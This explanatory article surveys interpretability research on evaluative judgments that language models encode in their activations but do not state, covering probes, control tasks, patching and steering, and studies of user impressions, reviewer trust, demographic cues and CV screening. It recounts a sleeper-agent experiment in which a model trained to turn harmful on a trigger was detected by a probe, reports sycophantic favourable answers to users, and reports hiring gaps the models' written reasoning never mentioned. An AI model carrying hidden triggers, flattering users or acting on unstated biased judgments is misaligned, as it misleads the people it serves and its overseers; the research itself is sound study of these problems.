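# Unspoken assessments of people and sources in language models, and how to detect them

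## What an unspoken assessment would be, and how researchers look for one

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it predicts, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, which researchers can record and search for information that doesn't appear in the written answer. An unspoken assessment is an evaluative judgment, such as "this author is careless" or "that outlet invents its figures", that is encoded in these numbers but not stated in the answer. Looking for such judgments is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks.

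Suppose a user pastes in two reports about a warehouse fire and asks for a summary. One is from a fire inspector who dates her visit and describes a burnt-out wiring cabinet. The other is from a blogger who is certain of arson, names nobody, and dates the fire to 31 June, a day that doesn't exist. The model writes a fair paragraph saying that accounts of the cause differ, with the inspector pointing to the wiring and the blogger to arson. It does not call either author unreliable.

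The conclusion that the model distrusts the blogger but leaves this out of its answer combines three claims that need different evidence. The claim of presence is that the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the two reports, carry information about which author is more reliable. The claim of omission is that the answer does not state this information. The claim of use is that the model's behaviour depends on the information, so that changing it would change the summary or the reply to some later question. For example, it might lead the model to give the inspector three sentences in the summary and the blogger one.

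Omission is common, since a summary leaves out nearly everything. Models also commonly hold information they don't use, and warnings about this are standard. For example, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A model can also use a judgment openly, for example by dropping the blogger's account and explaining why.

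A model may leave an assessment unspoken because nobody asked for it, or it may not state the assessment even when asked. In the fire example nobody asked the model about the authors, and a person summarising the reports for a colleague might well have left the matter out too. The natural check is to ask. If the model then names the blogger, it has given a stated assessment. If it replies that both authors seem equally credible while its activations separate them, the result is more interesting, but it may still have an ordinary explanation. Training may have pushed the model towards neutral answers, or the activations may separate the authors by something other than reliability. The question also adds text over which the model computes new activations, so even a frank answer does not prove that the judgment existed while the model was writing the summary.

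The search for unspoken assessments grew out of probes for truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote out both answers to each yes-or-no question. Without using labels, they then looked in the activations for a readout that gave the two answers probabilities that summed to one and weren't close to one half. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on labeled sentences, and it told true sentences from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) added experiments on whether the signal affects what the model outputs.

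Burns and colleagues also tried to produce the second kind of silence by putting wrongly answered questions ahead of the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. In one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the readout from the activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the models they tried did not imitate the errors, so the demonstration rests on UnifiedQA alone. Later results for truth probes are also mixed. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 open models and found that the common probes give no reliable direction for truth that carries over between datasets, and sometimes do worse than asking the model.

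### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, which is how the vector at "arson" can pick up something from the byline a few lines above. A second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Both add to it:

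$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. This running vector is called the residual stream. In most work on unspoken assessments, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

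The model in *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how a model that handles images and text represents news outlets, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation. A 300-token report therefore yields 8,400 activations, or about 30 million numbers. Researchers must choose which activations to examine. They usually choose those at the end of a statement or of the whole prompt, because a judgment about a complete sentence can only form once the sentence is complete. Marks and Tegmark found that information about a statement's truth collects over its last word and the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that nobody knows the right position in advance, and that a signal that arises in the middle of a sentence may not last to the end.

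The search is feasible because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. If reliability has such a direction, an activation that lies further along it expresses reliability more strongly, and a weighted sum of the activation's numbers measures how far along it lies. Barez and colleagues treat this correspondence as a hypothesis with good support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others.

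### A linear probe, worked by hand

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from an activation by such a weighted sum. The simplest recipe for the weights is the difference of means. Run the model over texts from sources that the researcher has labelled reliable, record one activation per text, and average them to get $\mu^+$. Do the same for the unreliable sources to get $\mu^-$. The probe's direction, and the score it gives to a new activation $h$, are then

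$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \theta \cdot h$$

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products.

In a simplified example, activations have two numbers instead of thousands. The reliable sources average (2, 1) and the unreliable ones average (0, 1), so the direction is (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). The reliable average scores 2×2 + 0×1 = 4 and the unreliable average scores 0, so the midpoint, 2, can serve as the threshold. A new text with the activation (1.6, 3) scores 2×1.6 + 0×3 = 3.2, which is above 2, so the probe classifies its source as reliable. The 3 in the second coordinate is larger than any number in the averages, but it does not affect the score because the two averages are the same in that coordinate.

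Another common way to get the weights is logistic regression, which adjusts them to separate the two groups as cleanly as possible. Marks and Tegmark argue that if another feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression can tilt the direction away from that other feature to reduce interference, so that the direction separates the groups well but no longer points along the feature of interest. The difference of means does not do this, which is one reason it is popular.

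The probe could produce these same numbers without detecting reliability, however. Suppose the first coordinate tracks sentence length, and the researcher's reliable sources happen to be official reports with long sentences, while the unreliable ones are blog posts with short sentences. The averages are still (2, 1) and (0, 1), the direction is still (2, 0), and the new text still scores 3.2. The probe is also just as accurate as before on further texts from the same collection. It fails only on a text that breaks the pattern, such as a reliable wire report written in short sentences. If that report has the activation (0.2, 1), it scores 0.4 and is classified as unreliable.

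A probe could realistically be picking up the length of the text instead of an assessment. Azaria and Mitchell noted that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length and the frequency of its words as well as on its truth, so anything that tracks this probability is also affected by length and word frequency. An easy check is to train a second classifier on surface features alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes one whose only input is the number of words in the prompt, and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses word statistics together with the lengths of the question and answer. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain more than surface information.

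### Testing for presence

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two reliable texts score 3.2 and 1.5 and two unreliable ones score 2.1 and 0.4, the reliable text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, with no need to choose a threshold. A high AUROC is evidence only that information separating the two groups is present, and it doesn't identify what that information is.

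In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to switch to harmful behaviour. They built a difference-of-means direction from an unrelated pair of texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. This direction distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. They attribute this to the two kinds of prompt lying so far apart in the activations that many directions would separate them. The result is very useful for detecting triggered prompts, but it is weak evidence that the direction means "danger". The same caution applies to a direction that a researcher has named "reliability".

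Control tasks test whether a probe's success comes from the activations or from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes for parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by learning them word by word. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The flexible probe could learn almost any labelling, so its extra tenth of a point on parts of speech is little evidence that it is the better probe. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear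 probe and 4.5 for the flexible one.

When a source is named in the text, a probe can learn the name instead of detecting the model's assessment. In *Brand-as-Memory*, a probe for the credibility of news outlets scored perfectly at every layer, including the earliest, where the model can hardly have assessed the outlet yet. The probe had learned which names went with which label. Probes for random labels on the same outlets averaged 0.64.

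A control task of this kind would not catch the sentence-length probe. Random labels have no connection to length, so the control probe would do badly and selectivity would be high despite the confound. Catching it requires a control designed around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, so that the control probe can use position just as well as the real one, and then subtracts the control's AUROC from the real probe's. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, averaging 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling labels only among sentences of equal length would control for length in the same way.

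A transfer test takes a probe trained in one domain and tries it in another, to check whether the model contains a general signal rather than one specific to the first domain. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and found that, in the larger models, the probes sorted true from false translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. They also tested a probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text. It did well where true statements were also the likely ones, but worse than chance on some sets where they were not, so truth and likelihood are not the same signal. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which is closer to the fire reports, describes one probe trained to tell sound from specious methodology and another trained to tell possible from impossible statistics. In unfamiliar domains, the methodology probe reached AUROCs of 0.83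 and 0.92, while the statistics probe stayed near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56.

Testing a probe in a new domain helps rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work there. If careful writers use long sentences in both medicine and sports reporting, a probe that tracks only sentence length will still transfer well. A failure to transfer is ambiguous too, since the model might encode reliability along a different direction in each domain.

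### Testing for use

Probing alone doesn't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two worked examples and then the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for the model to complete with TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapping in the stored activations at one position and one layer at a time. After each swap they recorded the log-odds of TRUE against FALSE, which is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Most swaps had little effect, except those at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last position, where the model is about to reply.

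With the fire reports, a researcher could run the blogger's text twice, once under his own byline and once under the inspector's, and patch an activation from one run into the other. If the summary or the log-odds of "wiring" shift, the patched activation affects the outcome. But that activation carries more than reliability, because the inspector's byline also brings in a profession and a name. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version that swaps only the part of the activation along the probe's direction. In the two-number example, that means swapping the first coordinate and leaving the second unchanged.

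Steering means adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Adding (2, 0) to the average unreliable activation (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the reliable average. Marks and Tegmark scaled their interventions in this way. On their measure of the effect, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. They took directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse, while the direction from logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy is not a measure of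 how much a direction affects the output.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, which supports the claim that the model uses it, but leaves uncertain what the direction represents. In the same experiment, the direction that separates likely from unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 when used for steering, although it had failed as a detector of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true and likely statements nearly coincide in the Spanish set, but they list the result among those they could not explain. Researchers can also remove a direction, which would turn the activation (1.6, 3) into (0, 3). If the model's behaviour changes, it was probably relying on that direction. If nothing changes, a redundant copy of the information may remain elsewhere.

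Detecting an omission requires none of these methods. Someone has to read the model's answers and, if its candour is in doubt, ask it directly. Two newer tools, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, turn activations into words without needing a label chosen in advance, and the same three claims apply to their output. There is also a dispute over whether a decoded signal counts as the model's own judgment, partly because a probe learns from labels that people assigned.

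### Why predicting text could reward keeping track of who is reliable

One reason a system that learns to predict text might represent reliability is that errors cluster. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned was certainly real or certainly not real. About 2.1% of mentions were marked not real. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be not real 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. One false mention therefore raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%. A model that detects the first can adjust its predictions for the rest of the article.

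They use an artificial world to calculate how much a model gains by telling correct texts from random ones. Each training text contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first fact whether the text is correct or random lowers its prediction loss on the second by the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit if half the texts are correct and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such texts. The models first memorised the individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, developed a linear separation between true and false.

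The artificial world makes the link between the two facts stronger than it is in the news articles. In the artificial world they are always right together or wrong together, whereas in the news articles the link is a doubling of a small number, and a reported event that did not happen is only a rough stand-in for a writer's mistake. But real models are trained on far more than news, and an encyclopedia and an anonymous message board differ much more than two newspaper articles do.

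An earlier experiment tested sources directly. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up definitions that each matched a meaningless alias to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition opened with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers (for example, xyz's occupation was given as queen), while definitions with the other tag never did. The tags thus behaved like a reliable and an unreliable source, and the model could learn which was which only from the data.

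In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, under both tags, with no questions that could show which definitions were right. When the experimenters then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched a definition more often if it had appeared under the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters or more. It shrank when the experimenters made the tag a weaker guide to correctness in the first stage, and disappeared when the tag carried no information. When the tag matched correctness 95% of the time, the model learned wrong definitions under the reliable tag more readily than right ones under the unreliable tag, which looks like trust in a source's reputation.

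On direct questions about whom an alias stands for, the model did better with definitions under a new third tag than with those under the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not know why. The data fit the idea that the model learns to discount the unreliable source at least as well as the idea that it learns to trust the reliable one. The experiment also concerns what a model absorbs in training, and does not show a model weighing two sources while it processes a single prompt. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the effect did not appear.

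They also trained linear probes to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the activations that the model computes while answering a question about that alias. The probes failed with the standard word order (tag, alias, person), even though the model's answers depended on the tag, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The most likely explanation is that, in the standard order, the source's record affected how strongly the model learned each definition during training, so the activations contained no label for the probes to find when the model answered the question.

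## Impressions of the person who wrote the text

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for judgments that language models make about the people who write prompts. They asked three chat models for their impression of a user, and trained probes to read an impression of the same user from the models' activations. When asked about "me", the models mostly gave favourable answers, almost regardless of what the user had written. The probes distinguished friendly users from hostile ones with 80 to 90% accuracy, and capable users from incapable ones with 75 to 85%. The three models, Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, have public weights and are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

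### Warmth and competence

Deas and McKeown took the two dimensions of an impression from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology about how people judge individuals and groups. Warmth is how friendly or combative someone's intent seems to an observer, and competence is how capable they seem of acting on it. According to the theory, people see their own group as high on both dimensions and stereotyped outsiders as low on at least one. When people meet someone, they tend to give warmth more weight than competence.

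A probe needs texts with labels, and Deas and McKeown had each model write its own. They started from 131 adjectives for warmth, such as "kind" and "unfriendly", and 104 for competence, such as "brilliant" and "helpless". They then instructed the model to write a sample message to a chatbot from a user with one of these traits, or with one of each, for example "friendly and meticulous". Every pair in both orders, plus every adjective alone, gives

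$$2 \times 131 \times 104 + 131 + 104 = 27{,}483$$

descriptions. Each model wrote ten messages per description, or 274,830 in all. For "caring and unintelligent", Llama-3.1 8B produced a user who writes "i dont no alot bout computors" and wants help with a new laptop. For "double-faced and dominating", it produced a paying customer who expects immediate and perfect answers.

They had the model write the messages because people form different impressions of the same person, so labels from human readers might not match the model's own associations. But each label records the trait named in the instruction, and some messages barely show that trait. For a user who is "unperceptive and supportive", OLMo-2 wrote only "Hi there, can you help me with something?" As a check, four researchers compared pairs of messages and picked the warmer or more competent one. Their choices matched the intended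 traits with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. If chance agreement is 50%, these values correspond to agreement on about 88% and 80% of the pairs.

### "What is your impression of me?"

Each model then judged the messages it had written. In the first-person version, the message opened a conversation, and the user asked in their next turn, "What is your impression of me?" In the third-person version, the model was asked for its impression of "the author of the following text" and then given the message. Either way, the model had to choose between a positive word ("warm" or "competent") and its opposite.

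For Llama-3.1 8B, the stated warmth matched the trait 51.67% of the time in the first person and 80.77% in the third. The corresponding rates were 47.67% and 61.54% for Llama-3.2 1B, and 47.68% and 74.01% for OLMo-2. For competence, the three models' rates were 52 to 57% in the first person and 60 to 65% in the third.

The first-person scores for warmth are about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Of the messages with a warmth trait, 48.1% had the trait "warm", so a model that always answered "warm" would score 48.1%. Llama-3.2 1B always gave that answer, and the other two models almost always did.

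Deas and McKeown connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to please the user. But the two versions differ in order as well as wording: the question comes before the message in the third-person version and after it in the first-person version. Attention in these models can only bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so the activations over the message can depend on the question only in the third-person version. Asking about "the author" after the message would show how much of the gap is due to the word "me".

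The forced choice also hides differences of degree. In the first person, Llama-3.1 8B called 98% of users competent, but on average the probability of "competent" was only 0.11 higher than that of "incompetent". If this margin was wider for the more capable users, the output probabilities carried an impression of them that the chosen word didn't show. An AUROC computed from the probabilities would test this, but Deas and McKeown scored the chosen word.

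They suggest that the favourable answers may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, because not all the models without it leaned towards positive answers. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The table gives the percentage of messages whose writer the model called warm, before and after tuning. The correct figure is 48.1% throughout.

| Model | "Me", untuned | "Me", tuned | "The author", untuned | "The author", tuned |
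|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 96.8 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.1 | 95.9 | 6.9 | 52.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 68.2 |

Only Llama-3.1 8B became much more favourable to "me" with tuning. OLMo-2 was equally favourable to "me" before and after tuning, but its answers about "the author" changed. On competence, every untuned model chose the positive word more than 99% of the time in both versions. These uniform answers are not necessarily flattery, because the prompts listed the positive word first and a tendency to repeat the first option would give the same result.

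Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, found a related mismatch without looking at activations. They compared models' questionnaire answers about how much they trusted each other with behavioural measures of trust, such as openness to persuasion. The correlations ranged from small to strongly negative.

### What the probes add

The probes were logistic regressions on the MLP output at each layer, trained separately for warmth and competence. Their accuracy rose quickly over the early layers, peaked around or before the middle of the model, and then slowly declined. Probes on the residual stream followed much the same pattern.

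For warmth, the probes beat the stated first-person answers by roughly 30 to 40 points. When the question treats the writer as a third party, most of this gap disappears for the best model, Llama-3.1 8B, whose 80.77% is at the lower end of the probes' range. For competence, Llama-3.1 8B's 65.06% is still 10 to 20 points below the probes, although the comparison is unfair because the probes were trained for this task and the model was not. The case for an unspoken assessment is therefore strongest when the model is talking to the person it has to judge.

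Deas and McKeown compared their probes with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in a message but ignores word order. The probes did better at most layers. The classifier predicted warmth far better than competence, probably because hostile messages contain different words ("why", "just", "even"), while messages from incapable users differ more in style.

Length, which could mislead a probe for reliability, explains little here. Llama-3.1 8B's warm messages averaged 30.6 in length and its cold ones 26.4, with a standard deviation of about 12.6 in both groups. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the best length cutoff would sort only about 57% of the messages correctly into warm and cold. For the other two models, the figure is 60 or 61%.

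It is less clear how general the probes are. There are 20 messages for each pair of traits. If those 20 are divided between the training and test data, a probe can do well by learning what each trait looks like separately. Holding out whole adjectives would better test whether the activations for kind, hospitable and honest users have something in common. Even then, a probe might be detecting the politeness of the text rather than the model's view of its writer. Deas and McKeown treat "impression" as an analogy and do not claim that models actively form impressions of people.

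### Links to the quality of answers

Deas and McKeown tested whether the impressions correlate with differences in behaviour. They had the three models answer the opening messages of 2,000 real chatbot conversations, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1 405B, graded the answers from 1 to 9. In all three models, higher probe readings for warmth and for competence correlated with higher grades.

They estimated the strength of this link with a regression that controls for message and answer length. As the probe's probability of warmth goes from 0 to 1, the odds of a better grade rise by a factor of 1.6 in Llama-3.1 8B and 2.9 in Llama-3.2 1B. But the differences in average grade were small. Llama-3.1 8B's answers averaged 7.99 for users the probe classed as warm and 7.72 for those it classed as cold, a difference that is not statistically significant. The largest difference for any model on either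 dimension was about half a point.

They also counted terms in the answers that signal hedging or vagueness. Users with low competence readings received more of these terms. In the regression, going from 0 to 1 on competence cuts the expected number by 50 to 69%, depending on the model. The averages again differ much less (0.72 terms per answer against 0.62 in Llama-3.1 8B), and the difference isn't significant in any model. For warmth, the regression and the averages point in opposite directions in all three models, so any link between warmth and hedging would be a guess.

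 That link remains unsupported.

Nobody labelled the real messages for warmth or competence, so the probes' accuracy is known only for the invented messages. Deas and McKeown also did not intervene in the activations, so the claim that the model uses its impressions is untested. A hostile or confused message may simply be harder to answer well, and the regression does not control for topic or difficulty. Steering the model along the warmth direction while keeping the message the same would show whether the impression itself changes the answer.

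### African American Language

The same probes gave lower readings for texts in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many African Americans. Deas and McKeown first compared 200 tweets in this variety with 200 in what they call White Mainstream English. In Llama-3.1 8B, readings for the writer's warmth and competence tended to be lower when a separate classifier associated the tweet more strongly with African American Language. The correlation was −0.32 for warmth and −0.52 for competence.

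Tweets by different people also differ in topic and tone, so Deas and McKeown then used matched texts that express the same content in both varieties. The African American Language versions again had lower competence readings. The difference in warmth was much smaller but still significant.

The messages the models invented for incompetent users help explain this. They contain a lot of informal spelling and online slang, such as "gonna" and "aight", which Deas and McKeown point out overlap with features of African American Language. A probe that learned to associate such spellings with incompetence would give the tweets low readings too. This explanation doesn't make the result harmless, because the association came from the models' own writing. But it doesn't show whether the models associate incompetence with these speakers in particular or with informal spelling in general. It is also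 unknown whether the low readings lead to worse answers, since the grades and hedging counts came from other messages.

### How trustworthy a reviewer seems

Trustworthiness is closer than warmth to what separates the inspector from the blogger in the fire example. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) looked for it in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 1,400 people's accounts of their own purchases. *Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka) explains that 365 crowd workers rated the texts, and that each text's label is the average of two ratings. The labels therefore record how trustworthy a writer seemed to two readers, not whether the account was true.

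Yeo and colleagues prompted each model to assess whether a review seemed trustworthy and answer with one word, "high" or "low". They recorded activations at the last position before the answer. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module, with 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%. The best probe was 66.5% accurate for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral.

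Each of these is the best of a very large number of probes. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 probes per model, and some of them will score well by luck. The test set has about 280 texts, so the accuracy of a probe that merely guesses has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{280}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The best of 1,024 guessing probes would therefore reach about 50 + 3.2 × 3, or 60%.

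This assumes that the two classes are equally large. Yeo and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and above on the five-point scale as high, and the scores they report for each class imply that about 55% of the test texts were in the high class. A probe that always answered "high" would therefore score about 55%. This raises the expected best score only slightly, to about 61%, because a guessing probe that favours "high" has a slightly better average score but its score also varies less.

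Llama's and Mistral's best probes score so far above this level that luck is very unlikely to explain them. Qwen's is less than a point above it and could well be luck. The level should be somewhat lower, because real heads share information and so amount to fewer than 1,024 independent draws, but the proper way to rule out luck would be to test the winning head on new texts. Yeo and colleagues also report that probes on the residual stream do at least as well. A real signal is more plausible there because there are far fewer probes to choose from.

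The data probably also included the models' stated views. Yeo and colleagues report accuracies of 56.8% for Llama, 56.1% for Qwen and 64.8% for Mistral before any fine-tuning. They do not explain how they obtained these predictions, but they probably used the models' one-word answers. If so, Mistral's answers match the readers' ratings nearly as well as its best probe does, which leaves little room for an unspoken assessment. Llama's best probe is about ten percentage points more accurate than its answers. That gap could reflect an unspoken assessment, but Llama's answers may also just follow a different standard from the readers', whereas a probe trained on the readers' ratings would learn the readers' standard.

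Models fine-tuned on the ratings reached accuracies of 63.3% to 66.9%, about the same as the best probes. The probes' accuracy may therefore be limited more by noisy labels than by a weak signal in the activations.

Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for qualities such as how fair the writer found the experience and how certain the writer felt about it. Fairness, certainty and the writer's own responsibility were among the easiest to decode, which they connect to psychological theories in which these qualities shape trust. However, they rank the qualities by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. F1 tends to be higher when positive cases are common. On trustworthiness, a probe that always answered "high" would score about 71, above the 66 to 69 of the best heads. So the ranking may partly reflect how often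 each quality was rated 3 or more.

### Preferences behind a refusal

When a model refuses to answer, the omission is plain, and an early attempt to look behind refusals dates from 2023. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, used questions such as whether Italy or Ethiopia is "more positive", which models like Mistral 7B declined to answer. Their probe gives each of the two words a score and turns the difference into log-odds, following the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons:

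$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ preferred to } b)}{P(b \text{ preferred to } a)} = \theta \cdot (h_a - h_b)$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the activations at the two words. Tang and colleagues trained the probe on harmless pairs, such as happy and sad, helping and stealing, or a larger and a smaller number. They then applied it to countries, religions and political views. In Mistral 7B, the probe ranked European countries above African ones in 65.6% of comparisons, and left-wing ideologies above right-wing ones in 59.6%.

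The probe responds to what a model has learned. In GPT-J, an older model, left-wing ideologies won 71.3% of the time, but only 44.7% in a version trained further on a far-right message board. This is weaker evidence that the model prefers some groups of people to others. A country's name may score well because it tends to appear in cheerful contexts. Tang and colleagues also did not test whether the scores affect anything the models do.

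### Descriptions of a person

Activations also encode descriptions of the user, such as their gender or social class. A description like "the user is a woman" is not an assessment in the sense used so far, because it makes a factual claim rather than an evaluation like "the user is incompetent." But descriptions can still affect how a model treats someone, and the evidence for this is better than it is for judgments of warmth and competence.

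In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 messages in which users explicitly describe themselves. Each message also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe has to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. The probes' AUROC was above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three largest of the four models.

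They then applied the probes to messages that give only a name or an occupation. This is a fairly demanding transfer test because the training data contained no such messages. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUROC of 0.989. When users mentioned their job, the probe's gender reading correlated with the actual share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models.

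Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models along the race and gender directions. Steering along race shifted the models' guesses of the user's parents' home country between France and Nigeria, and steering along gender changed their guesses of the user's first name. The models therefore use these directions at least when they have to guess something about the user.

The evidence on career advice is behavioural. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the user's sport into the prompt as a remembered fact and asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job. GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% when it was associated with women. When users instead asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time. Its activations are not public, so the test cannot show whether the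 model inferred a gender from the sport or linked the sport to the job directly.

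## Job applicants and the reasons a model leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs. Under some conditions, the models invited Black applicants to interview more often than White applicants with the same CV, and women more often than men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. When Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations to neutralise race and gender, the gaps nearly vanished.

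Each model received a job description and a CV, and decided whether to interview the applicant. It answered yes or no, either alone or with brief reasoning. The experiment used more than 100 real CVs from information technology. Between versions of a CV, only the name, the pronouns after it and the email address changed, so the same CV could come from Tamika Williams (She/her) or Todd Baker (He/him).

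### The details that made the gaps appear

Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and they seemed to work here when the prompt was plain. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, namely the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page.

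The table gives the race gap in interview rates for the four open models, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions in the raw results. A positive number means Black applicants had the higher interview rate. The last column shows the gap when the activations are also edited.

| Model | Plain prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
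| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The gender gaps favoured women and were mostly smaller, with 6.8 points in Mistral the largest of the four. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had race gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's details when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning shrank the gap, although it was still almost 4 points in GPT-4o. It grew again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for Claude 4 Sonnet here, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

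The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, so those passages don't seem to be the main reason the models favoured some groups.

Another possibility is that the added details made the models more selective, which exposed a preference that had little visible effect when they accepted most applicants. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the plain prompt and 40% with Meta's details. The same change in log-odds that raises an applicant's chance from 40% to 50% raises a 95% chance only to 96.6%. The two models with the largest gaps also had the largest drops in acceptance rate. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because under one of the instructions, GPT-4o's race gap grew from half a point with the plain prompt to 7 points with Meta's details, while its acceptance rate fell only from 69% to 61%.

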